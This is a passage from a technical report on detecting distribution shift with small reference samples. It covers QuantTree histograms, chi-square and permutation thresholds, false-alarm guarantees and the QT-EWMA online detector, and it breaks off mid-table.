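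In the setting where the plain version reached 16.5%, the squared distance from the mean is only about 3% larger for new vectors than for reference vectors. For the classifier, the gap is about 40%. The published thresholds are therefore unreliable with either Mahalanobis distance for an operator with 64 vectors. As with PCA, estimating the centres and covariances from separate data would restore the guarantee.

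### Clusters, cells and density trees

Other partitions differ from QuantTree mainly in whether their bins hold equal probability and in where their thresholds come from.

| Partition | Probability in each bin | Source of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| QuantTree | Equal reference counts, with a known distribution for the true probabilities | Simulation in advance |
| Kernel QuantTree | Equal reference counts, but the known distribution holds only approximately | The same simulation |
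| Equal-intensity k-means | Roughly equal, with at least 50 reference vectors per bin | Chi-square table |
| kdq-tree | Unequal, with a minimum count and a minimum cell size | Bootstrapping |
| Voronoi cells | Unequal | Bootstrapping |
| Density tree | Unequal, with cuts that follow the density | Bootstrapping on part of the reference sample |

Equal-intensity k-means, from *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning*, starts with the most isolated reference vector and groups it with its nearest neighbours until the group holds an equal share of the vectors. It repeats this with the remaining vectors, then uses the group averages as starting points for ordinary k-means clustering. If the resulting cluster sizes are too uneven, it increases the distances to the centres of crowded clusters so that those clusters lose members. If any cluster still has fewer than 50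 vectors, it starts again with one fewer cluster.

The minimum of 50 per bin is there because the chi-square table is accurate only for large counts. This minimum allows at most five bins with 256 reference vectors, two with 128 and one with 64. A single bin contains every vector, so the method can't detect shift for the classifier with 64 vectors.

The evidence on the power of equal-intensity k-means is contradictory. In the 2020 paper's own tests on eight changes built from real data, mostly with 2,000 reference vectors, it missed 32.6% of changed batches on average. Plain k-means missed 33.7%, a kdq-tree (here with a chi-square threshold) 38.5%, and QuantTree with the Pearson statistic 57.2%. Every method's average false positive rate was below 5%, although equal-intensity k-means reached 9.1% on one of the eight changes. In tests by Stucchi and colleagues, however, it came last of ten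 detectors, with an average rank of 9.37.

The two papers tested different kinds of change. Several of the 2020 tests altered the proportions of natural groups in the data, such as insect species, and bins that follow clusters are well suited to detecting such changes. Stucchi and colleagues mostly shifted the whole dataset in a random direction. On the particle data, which both papers used, equal-intensity k-means detected every change when one type of particle event replaced another, but its AUC was 0.51 when the data shifted. It relies on Euclidean distances, and the Euclidean version of Kernel QuantTree failed on the same shifted datasets.

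### Changes inside a bin

Suppose normal data are uniform between 0 and 1, and four bins divide the range into quarters. After a change, every value moves halfway towards the left edge of its bin, so 0.20 becomes 0.10 and 0.45 becomes 0.35. Half of the range is now empty, but each bin still receives a quarter of the data. The counts have the same distribution as before, so no statistic computed from them can detect the change, however many batches the operator collects. With eight equal bins, four would be empty. A batch of 32 would then have a Pearson statistic of at least 32, above the 5% threshold of roughly 21 for 64 reference values.

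Partial blindness is more common. If a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 moves its mean from 0 to 0.6, a bin from −0.2 to 0.8 holds 37% of the data both before and after. The bin loses data on its left side and gains the same amount on its right. The 2020 paper calls such a bin an offset partition. The loss is easy to express with total variation distance. If p_k and q_k are the bin probabilities before and after the change, and p and q are the densities, then

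½ Σ |q_k − p_k| ≤ ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx.

The right-hand side is the whole difference between the distributions, and the left-hand side is the part that the bins preserve. Splitting a bin never makes the left-hand side smaller, so the 2020 paper recommends small, compact bins that don't span the gaps between clusters. It also notes that nobody can rule out offset partitions without knowing the change.

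One alternative is to place the cuts after seeing the new data. Wang, Ziedins and colleagues (2012), in *Tree Models for Difference and Change Detection in a Complex Environment*, build trees whose cuts maximize the difference between two datasets. They compared fire records from a New Zealand town before and during a period that included a known arson spree. The most significant region had no suspicious fires in the earlier data and 41 in the later data. But a search over many cuts will find some region that looks different even when nothing has changed, so the operator has to correct the significance level for the search, which isn't necessary with a fixed partition.

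### How many bins

Using more bins preserves more of a change, but it increases the relative error in each bin's probability. When each of K bins contains the same number of reference vectors, a bin's true probability typically differs from its target by about √((K − 1)/N) of that target. For 64 vectors, the 22% given earlier for four bins rises to 48% with 16 and 70% with 32.

The Pearson statistic makes the trade-off easier to see. A change raises its average by about

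λ = ν Σ (q_k − π_k)² / π_k,

and its standard deviation under no change grows roughly in proportion to √(K − 1). An extra cut is worthwhile only if it raises λ by more than it raises the noise. Suppose a one-dimensional Gaussian moves by half a standard deviation. Going from two equal-probability bins to four raises λ by 46% but the noise by 73%, so two bins are better. In the uniform example, λ is zero with two or four equal bins but positive with three or eight. The best K therefore depends on a change that the operator hasn't seen yet.

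Frittoli and colleagues tested how the number of bins, K, affects detection with their online version of QuantTree. They tried every power of two from K = 2 to K = 512, with reference samples of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 vectors. For each setting they ran 5,000 Gaussian streams without a change and 5,000 in which the distribution rotated and shifted after 500 observations, and they measured the AUC of the statistic at observation 1,000. K = 16 and K = 32 gave the best results when averaged over 4, 16 and 64 dimensions. Detection was worse with two or four bins, or with 128 or more. Increasing the reference sample from 512 to 1,024 helped substantially, but further increases helped little.

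Stucchi and colleagues also found lower AUCs on most datasets with 32 bins and batches of 64 than with 16 bins and batches of 128. On a mixture of two Gaussians, for example, the AUC of QuantTree without PCA fell from 0.90 to 0.80. They attribute the lower AUCs to having fewer new vectors per bin. Halving the batch would have reduced power anyway, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from the extra bins.

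The smallest reference sample tested by Frittoli and colleagues had 512 vectors, eight times as many as the classifier's 64. With 512 vectors, the typical error in a bin's probability is 17% for 16 bins and 25% for 32. Keeping the error in that range allows only three to five bins with 64 vectors, and about eight to 16 with 256. These bin counts are an extrapolation, and they account only for error in the probabilities, not for how well the bins reveal changes. Four bins performed poorly in the original test even with ample reference data, so an operator with 64 vectors has to accept either bins too coarse to reveal many changes or probabilities too uncertain to reveal small ones.

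## What a small reference sample costs

Uncertain bin probabilities also raise the Pearson statistic when nothing has changed, because the statistic compares the new counts with expected counts that are slightly wrong. The usual chi-square threshold doesn't account for this error.

### Why the chi-square threshold is too low

The textbook threshold comes from the chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of K − 1. It is accurate when the operator knows the true bin probabilities and every bin receives many new vectors. A QuantTree operator knows only the mean of each bin probability, π̃_k, from the Dirichlet distribution. The statistic can compare the counts with νπ̃_k, as in the correction by Frittoli and colleagues.

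The count y_k then varies for two reasons. With p_k fixed, it has the binomial variance νp_k(1 − p_k), which averages νπ̃_k(1 − π̃_k)(N + 1)/(N + 2) over reference samples. The probability p_k also differs between reference samples, with variance π̃_k(1 − π̃_k)/(N + 2), and this contributes ν² times as much to the variance of the count. Adding the two gives

Var(y_k) = νπ̃_k(1 − π̃_k)(N + 1 + ν)/(N + 2).

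Dividing by νπ̃_k and summing over the bins gives the mean of the statistic when nothing has changed:

E[T_P] = (K − 1)(N + 1 + ν)/(N + 2).

The mean is therefore too large by a factor of roughly 1 + ν/N. With 64 reference vectors, batches of 64 and 16 bins, the mean is 15 × 129/66 = 29.3 instead of 15. The chi-square cutoff for a 5% false positive rate is 25, so the average normal batch exceeds it, and more than half of normal batches would raise an alarm. The classifier does better with four bins and batches of 32. Its mean is 4.4 instead of 3, and the cutoff of 7.8 gives a false positive rate of about 15%.

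Larger batches make the problem worse. If the operator collected 640 new vectors to gain power but kept the same 64 reference vectors and four bins, about 87% of normal batches would exceed the cutoff, because the test would be detecting the errors in the reference sample.

Boracchi and colleagues attribute the excess false positives in their chi-square tests to having too few reference vectors per bin, and report that the excess shrank with the larger reference sample. But ν/N was 1/64 in both of their setups, so the mean was only about 1.5% too large in each. The improvement more likely came from the larger batches, which raised the expected number of new vectors per bin from two to eight in the 32-bin version.

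Multiplying the cutoff by (N + 1 + ν)/(N + 2) corrects most of the error. For the classifier with four bins, the corrected cutoff is 11.5, which agrees with the simulated threshold of between 11 and 12. The correction is less accurate with 16 bins, where only four reference vectors define each bin and the statistic is more skewed than a chi-square variable.

### Four sources of thresholds

Simulating the threshold in advance avoids the approximation, but only works for a distribution-free statistic. For other statistics, the operator has to get the threshold from the data by bootstrapping or permutation.

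Frittoli and colleagues bootstrapped the threshold of a detector called SPLL, which fits a mixture of Gaussians to the reference sample and monitors the likelihood of new batches. They used a quarter of the reference sample to fit the mixture and the rest to set the threshold. Even with 4,096 reference vectors, false alarms came sooner than intended, which they attribute to inaccurate thresholds. They didn't test SPLL with smaller samples because it needs so much data. Splitting the classifier's 64 vectors the same way would leave 16 to fit a distribution in 16 dimensions and 48 to estimate the tail of the statistic's distribution.

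A permutation test pools the 64 reference vectors with the 32 new ones and shuffles them. It treats the first 64 as the reference, recomputes the statistic and repeats this B times. If nothing has changed, all 96 vectors are independent draws from P, so the real arrangement is no more likely than any shuffled one to give a large value. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one)/(B + 1),

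and the detector raises an alarm when p is at most α. Song explains that this controls false positives at any sample size, provided every shuffle repeats each step that used the distinction between old and new data.

A permutation test could fix Kernel QuantTree's excess false alarms, which its fitted covariances caused. If the test recomputed the centres, covariances and bins in every shuffle, the false positive rate would be at most 5%, even with 64 reference vectors. The test could also refit PCA in every shuffle.

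A small reference sample requires more computation, because the operator can't look up a threshold and has to rebuild the detector for each of B shuffles of the data, for every batch. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so an ARL0 of 5,000 with batches of 32, which requires a false-alarm rate of 0.64% per batch, takes at least 156 shuffles. Shuffling also requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering is equally likely when nothing has changed. Consecutive readings from a sensor usually aren't exchangeable.

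| Source of threshold | What it needs | Main drawback with 64 reference vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square table | Many new vectors per bin and a batch much smaller than the reference | Far too many false alarms without a correction for ν/N |
| Bootstrapping | Reference data to resample, usually separate from the data used for fitting | Too little data to estimate the tail of the statistic |
| Permutation | Exchangeable data and a full recomputation for each shuffle | Slow, with a new calculation for every batch |
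| Simulation in advance | A distribution-free statistic | Excludes rotations and distances fitted to the same sample |

Permutation and simulation both control the false positive rate exactly at N = 64, but their guarantees are marginal.

### One operator, one reference sample

A simpler detector shows how much the false positive rate can vary between reference samples under a marginal guarantee. Suppose the detector scores each observation with a formula chosen without the reference data, and the operator sets the alarm level at the fifth largest of 100 reference scores. The true false positive rate then follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores, by the same argument as for a QuantTree cut. Its mean is 5/101, or 0.050, and its standard deviation is 0.021.

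About one in ten reference samples gives a rate above 7.8%, and about one in ten gives a rate below 2.5%. The operator's own rate is fixed once the reference scores are collected, but the operator doesn't know what it is.

QuantTree has the same problem. For the classifier with four bins, batches of 32 and a threshold of 11.5, a rough calculation gives a false positive rate of about 1%, or one false alarm every 3,400 observations or so, if the bins have exactly their expected probabilities. In the unluckiest 5% of reference samples, the rate is above 14%, or at least one false alarm every 230 observations. Every bin holds exactly 16 reference vectors in both cases, so the operator can't tell from the counts which one applies.

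A company that installs the detector at 1,000 hospitals, each with its own reference sample, can use the marginal rate to predict the total number of false alarms. A single hospital has only one reference sample, so its own false alarm rate may differ from the marginal rate. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) argue that the conditional guarantee is the relevant one when people keep using the same estimates after an alarm or use them to run several monitors.

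### Why the average run length is misleading

Once the reference sample is fixed, each test on separate new data has the same probability p of a false alarm, so the average wait for one is 1/p tests. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) gives the same result for a multivariate chart with estimated parameters.

For the detector with 100 scores, the average wait for a false alarm is the average of 1/p over reference samples, which is 100/4 = 25 observations. Inverting the average rate of 5% gives only 20, because a rate below the average lengthens the wait by more than a rate equally far above it shortens it. For example, rates of 2.5% and 7.5% average 5%, but the corresponding waits are 40 and 13.3 observations, which average 26.7.

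The ARL0 formula of Frittoli and colleagues, ν/α, is only a lower bound when the false positive rate varies between reference samples. Their batch version of QuantTree did have a longer ARL0 than the target in their experiments. SPLL's ARL0 was shorter than its target because bootstrapping only estimates the threshold that would give a false positive rate of α.

A long ARL0 is therefore weak evidence that false alarms will be rare. Suppose the operator uses the largest of the 100 reference scores as the alarm level. The false positive rate p then follows Beta(1, 100), and the average of the expected run length, 1/p, is infinite. A few reference samples contain such an extreme score that false alarms almost never happen, and those samples dominate the average. But half of all reference samples give an expected run length below 145, and one in ten gives less than 44. The chance of a false alarm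 within the first 100 new observations is 50%, because the largest of the 200 scores is equally likely to be old or new.

Adjusting the threshold to bring the average number of observations until a false alarm (ARL0) back to its target makes early false alarms more common. An operator who wants an ARL0 of 20 instead of 25 can use the sixth largest score as the threshold, since 100/5 = 20. This raises the average false positive rate to 5.9% and the chance of a false alarm in the first five observations to 26%, compared with 23% for a test with the same ARL0 and a known false positive rate.

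Gandy and Kvaløy reached the same conclusion about control charts, which factories use to track whether a process is still running normally. They studied a CUSUM chart, which adds up deviations above an expected level and restarts from zero whenever the sum becomes negative. They found that correcting the average run length for estimation error goes "in the wrong direction" because it produces more charts with short run lengths.

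Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior*, points out that charts in earlier work by Maravelakis and Castagliola detected a change sooner when they had less reference data. The charts tracked a moving average of the variance, with limits set so that the average run length before a false alarm was always 370.4. They detected a 20% rise in the standard deviation after an average of 13.1 samples with 10 reference groups, 20.5 with 80 groups, and 22.6 with the true variance known. With less reference data, a few extremely long runs inflated the average run length, so the researchers had to tighten the limits to bring it down to 370.4. Tighter limits detect changes sooner but also raise more early false alarms.

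Knoth calculated the chance that a chart designed to average 500 samples before a false alarm would run for more than 100,000. It was about 10% with 10 reference groups and 2% with 30.

### Guarantees for the sample in hand

A conditional guarantee also has to allow for exceptions, because any finite reference sample can be unrepresentative. It usually caps the false positive rate at α for, say, 90% of the reference samples the operator might have drawn. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) therefore calls for every claimed guarantee to specify its probability level, along with the chart, the estimator, the reference sample size and the quantity being controlled.

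A control chart that ignores estimation error can need thousands of reference observations to perform as intended. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) examined a chart with one unknown parameter and a target run length of 370.4, using between 30 and 8,000 reference observations. At least half of the reference samples gave a run length below the target, and the average came close to it only with more than 5,000 observations. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) likewise found that a chart for counts with many zeros could need more than 5,000. It offers adjusted limits for smaller samples, but Knoth's objection applies to them because they target the average run length.

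Gandy and Kvaløy adjust the threshold by bootstrapping instead. They draw artificial reference samples from the real one and estimate a threshold from each. They then calculate the threshold that a chart built from each artificial sample would need if the original reference sample were the true distribution. The gaps between the estimated and needed thresholds show how far off an estimate from a sample of that size tends to be, and the method raises the original threshold enough to cover 90% of these gaps.

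A bootstrap adjustment was tested with CUSUM charts on Gaussian data and a target run length of 100. With 50 reference observations and no adjustment, only about half of the charts reached the target, and more than 20% had a run length below 50. With the adjustment, about 90% reached it. This version of the bootstrap assumed Gaussian data and missed the target on exponential data. A version without that assumption did well on exponential data, especially with 500 reference observations. Its nominal 90% guarantee for the threshold held in 87% of Gaussian simulations with 50 observations and 90% with 500.

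Most detectors in this report test each batch separately, like a Shewhart control chart, which uses only the latest measurement. Gandy and Kvaløy mainly recommend the parametric bootstrap for Shewhart charts, because their false alarms depend on the extreme tail of the distribution, and a small sample contains little information about it. The parametric bootstrap assumes a form for the distribution, so an operator who can't make that assumption needs another method.

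The alarm level can be set from the reference scores themselves. With 100 scores, setting it at the second largest keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for 96% of reference samples, while setting it at the third largest does so for only 88%. With fewer than 45 scores, even setting it at the largest keeps the rate that low for less than 90% of reference samples.

Guaranteeing a low false positive rate takes far more data. 90% confidence that the rate is at most 0.64% requires 359 reference scores, or almost 11,500 reference vectors if each score comes from a batch of 32.

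QuantTree can do better because its bin probabilities follow a known distribution. The operator could simulate many sets of bin probabilities, find the 5% threshold for each set and use a value at least as high as 90% of those thresholds. By a rough calculation, this value is about 14 for the classifier, compared with 11.5 for the marginal guarantee. The average false positive rate would fall to around 2%.

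### The price of a conditional guarantee

Gandy and Kvaløy found that their adjustment lengthened detection delays "only slightly". But Knoth objects that conditional guarantees usually make the limits quite wide and slow detection, and that the guarantees are hard to explain to practitioners.

Part of the difference may come from the size of the change. The CUSUM experiments were designed around a shift of one standard deviation, which is large for a chart that accumulates evidence. A test of a single score can't accumulate evidence, so a stricter threshold lowers its detection rate more. If a Gaussian score rises by two standard deviations, a one-sided test detects the rise 64% of the time at the 5% level and 48% at the 2% level. Moving the threshold from the fifth largest of 100 scores to the second largest lowers detection by roughly the same amount.

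Knoth instead limits the chance of a false alarm during the planned life of the chart, for example to 25% over 1,000 points. This is easier to explain, and it avoids averaging the run lengths, so a few extremely long runs can't distort the threshold. But the 25% is still an average over reference samples, and an operator with an unlucky sample can face a much higher chance. For a single deployment that will run for months on 64 vectors, the conditional guarantee seems worth its drawbacks if false alarms are expensive.

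### A ceiling on power

Collecting more new data can't fully compensate for a small reference sample. An operator with unlimited new data would know Q exactly, but would still have only the N reference vectors to help decide whether those vectors came from Q or from another distribution.

Let A be the set of reference samples that would lead to an alarm. The operator doesn't know P, so the test must control false positives for any distribution that normal data might have, including Q. If nothing has changed, the reference vectors are N independent draws from Q, and the probability of A is at most α. If the reference vectors came from P instead, the probability of A is the power. The probabilities of any event under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between them, so

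power ≤ α + TV(P^N, Q^N),

where P^N and Q^N are the distributions of N independent draws from P and Q. A finite batch can't beat this limit, because anyone who knew Q could simulate such a batch.

Song notes that when P and Q are equally likely, the best possible classifier beats random guessing by half the total variation distance between them. TV(P^N, Q^N) therefore measures how reliably anyone could tell whether a set of N draws came from P or Q.

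For a Gaussian variable with known variance, the exact limit is lower than this general bound. Suppose the mean has moved by 0.25 standard deviations in a known direction. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best possible power with unlimited new data is Φ(0.25√N − 1.645), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a finite batch, Nν/(N + ν) replaces N.

| Reference size N | Power with 32 new values | Power with 256 new values | Power with unlimited new values |
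|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 128 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

With 16 reference values, new data beyond the first few dozen hardly help. With 64, the operator would miss this shift more than a third of the time even with unlimited new data. With batches of 32, increasing the reference from 64 to 256 raises the power only from 0.31 to 0.38. It makes sense to enlarge whichever sample is smaller.

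These figures are optimistic because they assume that the direction of the shift and the variance are known. If the mean could have moved either way, the limit for N = 64 falls from 0.64 to 0.52. A detector that must also look for changes in spread, shape or correlation will usually have even less power against this shift.

The symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence gives a cruder limit that holds for any kind of change in any number of dimensions. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality,

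TV(P^N, Q^N) ≤ ½√(N · sKL(P, Q)).

With 64 reference vectors and an sKL of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.4. No test with a 5% false positive rate can then have power above 45%, however much new data it uses. If the sKL is 1 instead, the right-hand side is 4, so the inequality places no limit on power.

Frittoli and colleagues tested this loss by running their online QuantTree detector on one-dimensional data that changed from uniform to Gaussian, and comparing it with a version that knew the true bin probabilities. The version with the true probabilities detected the change much better when N was small, and the gap narrowed as N rose from 64 to 256. Both versions used the same bins and the same new data, so the difference came from errors in the estimated probabilities.

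The limit also applies to evidence accumulated over many batches if the reference sample stays fixed. A monitor can raise the limit by adding new observations to the reference while it runs, at the risk of including data collected after the distribution has changed.

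## Monitoring a stream one observation at a time

Batch tests can raise an alarm only when a batch is full, and they ignore earlier batches. One remedy is to test the most recent observations each time a new one arrives. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) describes running QuantTree this way, with the latest 256 observations, 16 bins and the Pearson statistic. But neighbouring windows share 255 of their 256 observations, so their statistics are almost the same. The chi-square table gives the chance that any one window exceeds the threshold, but the operator needs to know how long it will be before the first one does.

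*Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams Controlling False Alarms* (Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi, 2021) presents QT-EWMA, a detector that keeps the QuantTree bins but replaces the window with a weighted average. Its thresholds control the time to the first false alarm.

### Updating the bin shares

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives each observation slightly less weight than the one after it. Roberts introduced EWMA control charts in 1959 to detect a change in a mean. *NEWMA* (2018), which presents a related kernel-based method, notes that the normal value must be known in advance, and that this severely limits the chart's use. QuantTree avoids this problem because the expected probability of each bin, π̃_k, is known whatever P is.

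QT-EWMA starts with a running share Z_k for each bin, equal to π̃_k. It then does the following for every new vector.

1. Find the vector's bin. Set y_k to 1 for that bin and to 0 for the others.
2. Update all the running shares with Z_k,t = (1 − λ)Z_k,t−1 + λy_k,t, where λ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1.
3. Compute T_t = Σ (Z_k,t − π̃_k)²/π̃_k, which has the same form as the Pearson statistic.
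4. Raise an alarm if T_t exceeds the threshold h_t for that step.

In one example, the classifier has 64 reference vectors, four bins and λ = 0.05, the value that Nogara Notarianni and colleagues use in their follow-up work. The first two new vectors both land in bin 1.

| Bin | Expected share | Running share after one vector | Running share after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.246 | 0.284 | 0.320 |
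| 2 | 0.246 | 0.234 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.234 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.262 | 0.248 | 0.236 |

The first update gives bin 1 a share of 0.95 × 0.246 + 0.05 = 0.284 and multiplies the other shares by 0.95. The departures from the expected shares are 0.0377, −0.0123, −0.0123 and −0.0131, so

T₁ = 0.0377²/0.246 + 2 × 0.0123²/0.246 + 0.0131²/0.262 = 0.0077.

The second update gives bin 1 a share of 0.95 × 0.284 + 0.05 = 0.320. The departures grow to 0.0735, −0.0240, −0.0240 and −0.0255, and T₂ = 0.0291. If the second vector had landed in bin 2 instead, T₂ would have been 0.0098.

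The parameter λ determines how much weight QT-EWMA gives to older observations. At λ = 0.05, the last 60 observations carry 95% of the weight, although Frittoli and colleagues stress that an online statistic uses the whole stream. In the long run, a running share is as variable as a plain average of (2 − λ)/λ observations, which is 39 at this setting. QT-EWMA therefore uses about as much data as a batch of 39, and much of its advantage over batches of 32 must come from checking after every observation.

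A smaller λ would reduce the noise from the new data but not the errors in the bin probabilities. For the classifier with 64 reference vectors, those errors already contribute three times as much variance as the new data at λ = 0.01. A smaller λ also slows the reaction to a large change. At λ = 0.05, a running share covers half the distance to its new value in about 14 observations and 90% of it in 45.

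### Thresholds that change with time

The running shares start exactly at their expected values, so T_t is small at first even if the data have already changed. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) gives the standard formula for the growth of an EWMA's standard deviation (with λ as the weight on the past, the reverse of the convention here). Combining it with the Dirichlet distribution of the bin probabilities gives the mean of T_t when nothing has changed:

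E[T_t] = (K − 1)[(N + 1)a_t + b_t²]/(N + 2),

where a_t = λ(1 − (1 − λ)^(2t))/(2 − λ) measures the noise in the new vectors, and b_t = 1 − (1 − λ)^t measures how far the running shares have moved towards the true bin probabilities. For the classifier, the mean is 0.0075 after one vector, 0.056 after ten and 0.121 in the long run. If the operator knew the true bin probabilities, the long-run mean would be only 0.077. A constant threshold high enough for the later observations would make the detector almost blind during the first few.

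To find the sequence of thresholds, Frittoli and colleagues simulated a million runs with no change. For each run they drew a set of bin probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution, drew the bins of 5,000 successive observations and computed T₁ to T₅₀₀₀. For a target ARL0 of 1,000, they set h₁ so that one in 1,000 of the T₁ values would exceed it. They discarded the runs above h₁, set h₂ from the T₂ values of the remaining runs, and continued in the same way to the end.

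In symbols, the thresholds satisfy

P(T_t > h_t | no earlier alarm) = α = 1/ARL0 at every step t.

Without the discarding, the average run length would be too long. T_t closely resembles T_t−1, so values above the threshold tend to come in clusters. If one in 1,000 values exceeded its threshold, the average wait for the first cluster would be longer than 1,000 observations.

The discarding also leaves few runs for setting the late thresholds. About 6,700 of the million runs last to step 5,000 when ARL0 is 1,000, but only about 45 do when it is 500, which is far too few to estimate a value that one run in 500 exceeds. Frittoli and colleagues therefore have good reason to finish the procedure by fitting a smooth curve in powers of 1/t to the thresholds. The curve also provides thresholds beyond step 5,000. They published curves for ARL0 values from 500 to 20,000, but an operator who changes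 λ, the target shares or N has to run the simulation again.

The alarm probability can't be exactly α at the start, because T_t has only a few possible values. With four bins, 64 reference vectors and an ARL0 of 1,000, the simulated thresholds can't produce a false alarm before the seventh vector. The most extreme outcome for six vectors is that they all fall in the same one of the first three bins, and this happens by chance in 0.12% of runs, which is more than the α of 0.1%. The effect on the average run length is negligible.

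### Checking the run length

A constant alarm probability α gives the run length a geometric distribution, so the chance of a false alarm by step t is 1 − (1 − α)^t, as given earlier. Keeping α constant is a stricter requirement than having the right average run length. It is easy to test by inserting a change at a known step and counting the streams in which the detector raises an alarm before that step. The two papers on QT-EWMA put the change at steps 300 and 500.

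| Target ARL0 | Expected false alarms before step 300 | Expected false alarms before step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 9.5% |

QT-EWMA came close to these figures on simulated and real data, including with 64 reference vectors. Its average run length also matched the target, whereas batch QuantTree's was too long.

The difference arises because simulated histograms are discarded once they raise an alarm. Those with badly wrong bin probabilities tend to do so early, so the later thresholds come mainly from histograms with more accurate probabilities and are lower. Batch QuantTree keeps the same threshold throughout, so reference samples that happen to give accurate probabilities produce long waits before an alarm, and these inflate its average.

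Gandy and Kvaløy warned that correcting the average run length leads to more early false alarms. QT-EWMA avoids this because its thresholds fix the probability of a false alarm by each step, not just the average run length. But both quantities are still averaged over possible reference samples, so an operator's monitor, which relies on one sample, can perform much worse.

### Learning from new data

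The operator's reference sample may be small only because the system is new. Every vector that arrives before a change is another draw from P, so using it would improve the estimated bin probabilities.

Lunghi's master's thesis, *Incremental QuantTree* (2019–20), updates the histogram one batch at a time. Lunghi kept the bin boundaries fixed and updated the bin probabilities, because moving one boundary to preserve a bin's share of the data would force others to move. The thresholds then depend on how much data the histogram has absorbed, so Lunghi trained a neural network on simulated thresholds to predict new ones quickly.

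QT-EWMA-update, from the 2022 paper, works one observation at a time. It also leaves the boundaries alone, but replaces the fixed π̃_k in the statistic with an estimate that starts at π̃_k and follows

p̂_k,t = (1 − ω_t)p̂_k,t−1 + ω_t y_k,t, with ω_t = 1/(β(N + t)).

The parameter β, which is at least 1, controls the speed of learning. With β = 1, the rule gives every vector equal weight, as if the new vectors had been in the reference sample from the start. If the classifier's first new vector lands in bin 1, the bin's expected share rises from 0.246 to 0.258 with β = 1, but only to 0.248 with β = 5. QT-EWMA is the limiting case in which β is infinite and the expected shares never change.

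The rule depends only on which bins the vectors fall into, so the statistic remains distribution-free and the same kind of simulation gives thresholds for any chosen β.

The detector may learn the change before it raises an alarm, because until then it treats vectors from Q as normal and its expected shares drift towards the changed ones. After t new vectors, the original estimate's weight is roughly (N/(N + t))^(1/β). The table applies this formula to a reference sample of 64.

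| β | Weight on the original estimate after 500 normal vectors | Weight on changed vectors 1,000 observations after a change at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 48% |
| 2 | 34% | 28% |
| 5 | 65% | 12% |
| 10 | 80% | 6% |

Frittoli and colleagues measured the trade-off on one-dimensional data that changed from uniform to Gaussian at step 1,000, using β values of 2, 5 and 10. Right after the change, the updating detector had a higher AUC than plain QT-EWMA, particularly with 64 reference values. Its AUC then fell over the next 1,000 observations, most steeply with β = 2, while QT-EWMA's kept rising. At 28% contamination, the gap between the new and expected shares is 72% of its real size, so the part of the statistic due to the change is about half what it would be without contamination.

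Frittoli and colleagues chose β = 5 for their other experiments because it gave the best results in this one. This setting is cautious. By a rough calculation, after 500 normal vectors the bin probabilities are only as accurate as they would be with a reference sample of about 150, even though 564 vectors are available. The estimates converge to the true probabilities for any finite β, but slowly, although Frittoli and colleagues single out β = 1 as the setting that makes them converge. Halving the original error takes about 64 new vectors with β = 1 and about 2,000 with β = 5.

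### When to stop learning

Frittoli and colleagues also propose freezing the estimates once the total number of reference and new vectors reaches S. With 64 reference vectors and S = 512, learning stops after 448 observations. A later change can't contaminate the estimates, and an earlier one has only a limited effect on them. For example, if the change comes at step 250 and β = 5, changed vectors make up about 9% of the final estimate.

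On 16-dimensional Gaussian streams with an sKL of 2 and a target ARL0 of 2,000, stopping learning at S = 512 or S = 1,024 shortened detection delays. With S = 512 and a reference sample of 64 or 128, changes at steps 500, 750 and 1,000 took about equally long to detect because learning had already stopped. A change at step 250 took longer to detect.

The rule offers the least protection soon after deployment, when the reference sample is smallest and each new vector has the most influence. Gradual drift that begins before learning stops is also a problem, because no single observation looks unusual and the expected shares follow the drift. Testing each vector before learning from it doesn't prevent this. Changes too small to raise an alarm quickly contaminate the estimates most, and they are also the changes for which accurate estimates matter most.

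With 256 reference vectors, updating helped only marginally in these experiments, and Frittoli and colleagues recommend plain QT-EWMA once the reference sample is large enough.

### The experiments

The 2022 paper compared six detectors with 64, 128, 256 and 4,096 reference vectors, although not every detector ran at every size. Three of them, QT-EWMA, QT-EWMA-update and batch QuantTree, used QuantTree histograms with 32 bins.

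- SPLL, the batch likelihood test described earlier, ran only with 4,096 reference vectors.
- SPLL-CPM uses SPLL's Gaussian mixture to turn each new vector into a likelihood score. It then compares the scores before and after each possible change point, using only their ranks.
- Scan-B compares the latest window of data with windows from the reference sample by means of a kernel. It didn't run with 64 reference vectors because its smallest recommended configuration needs 100.

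The researchers used Gaussian streams in 4, 16 and 64 dimensions, seven real datasets with artificial shifts, and the INSECTS sensor recordings, from which they assembled 30 real changes. For each setting, they ran 5,000 streams without a change to measure run lengths and 1,000 streams of 10,000 observations with a change at step 500 to measure delays.

QT-EWMA, QT-EWMA-update and SPLL-CPM controlled the average run length in all settings, and their early false alarms were close to what a geometric distribution predicts. SPLL raised false alarms too often. Scan-B missed its target run length by a wider margin as the target increased, because its constant threshold comes from an approximation that requires large windows.

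Detection speed depended on the data and on the size of the reference sample.

| Data | Shortest delay with 64 to 256 reference vectors | Shortest delay with 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 16 and 64 dimensions | SPLL-CPM, then QT-EWMA-update | SPLL; Scan-B also beat QT-EWMA |
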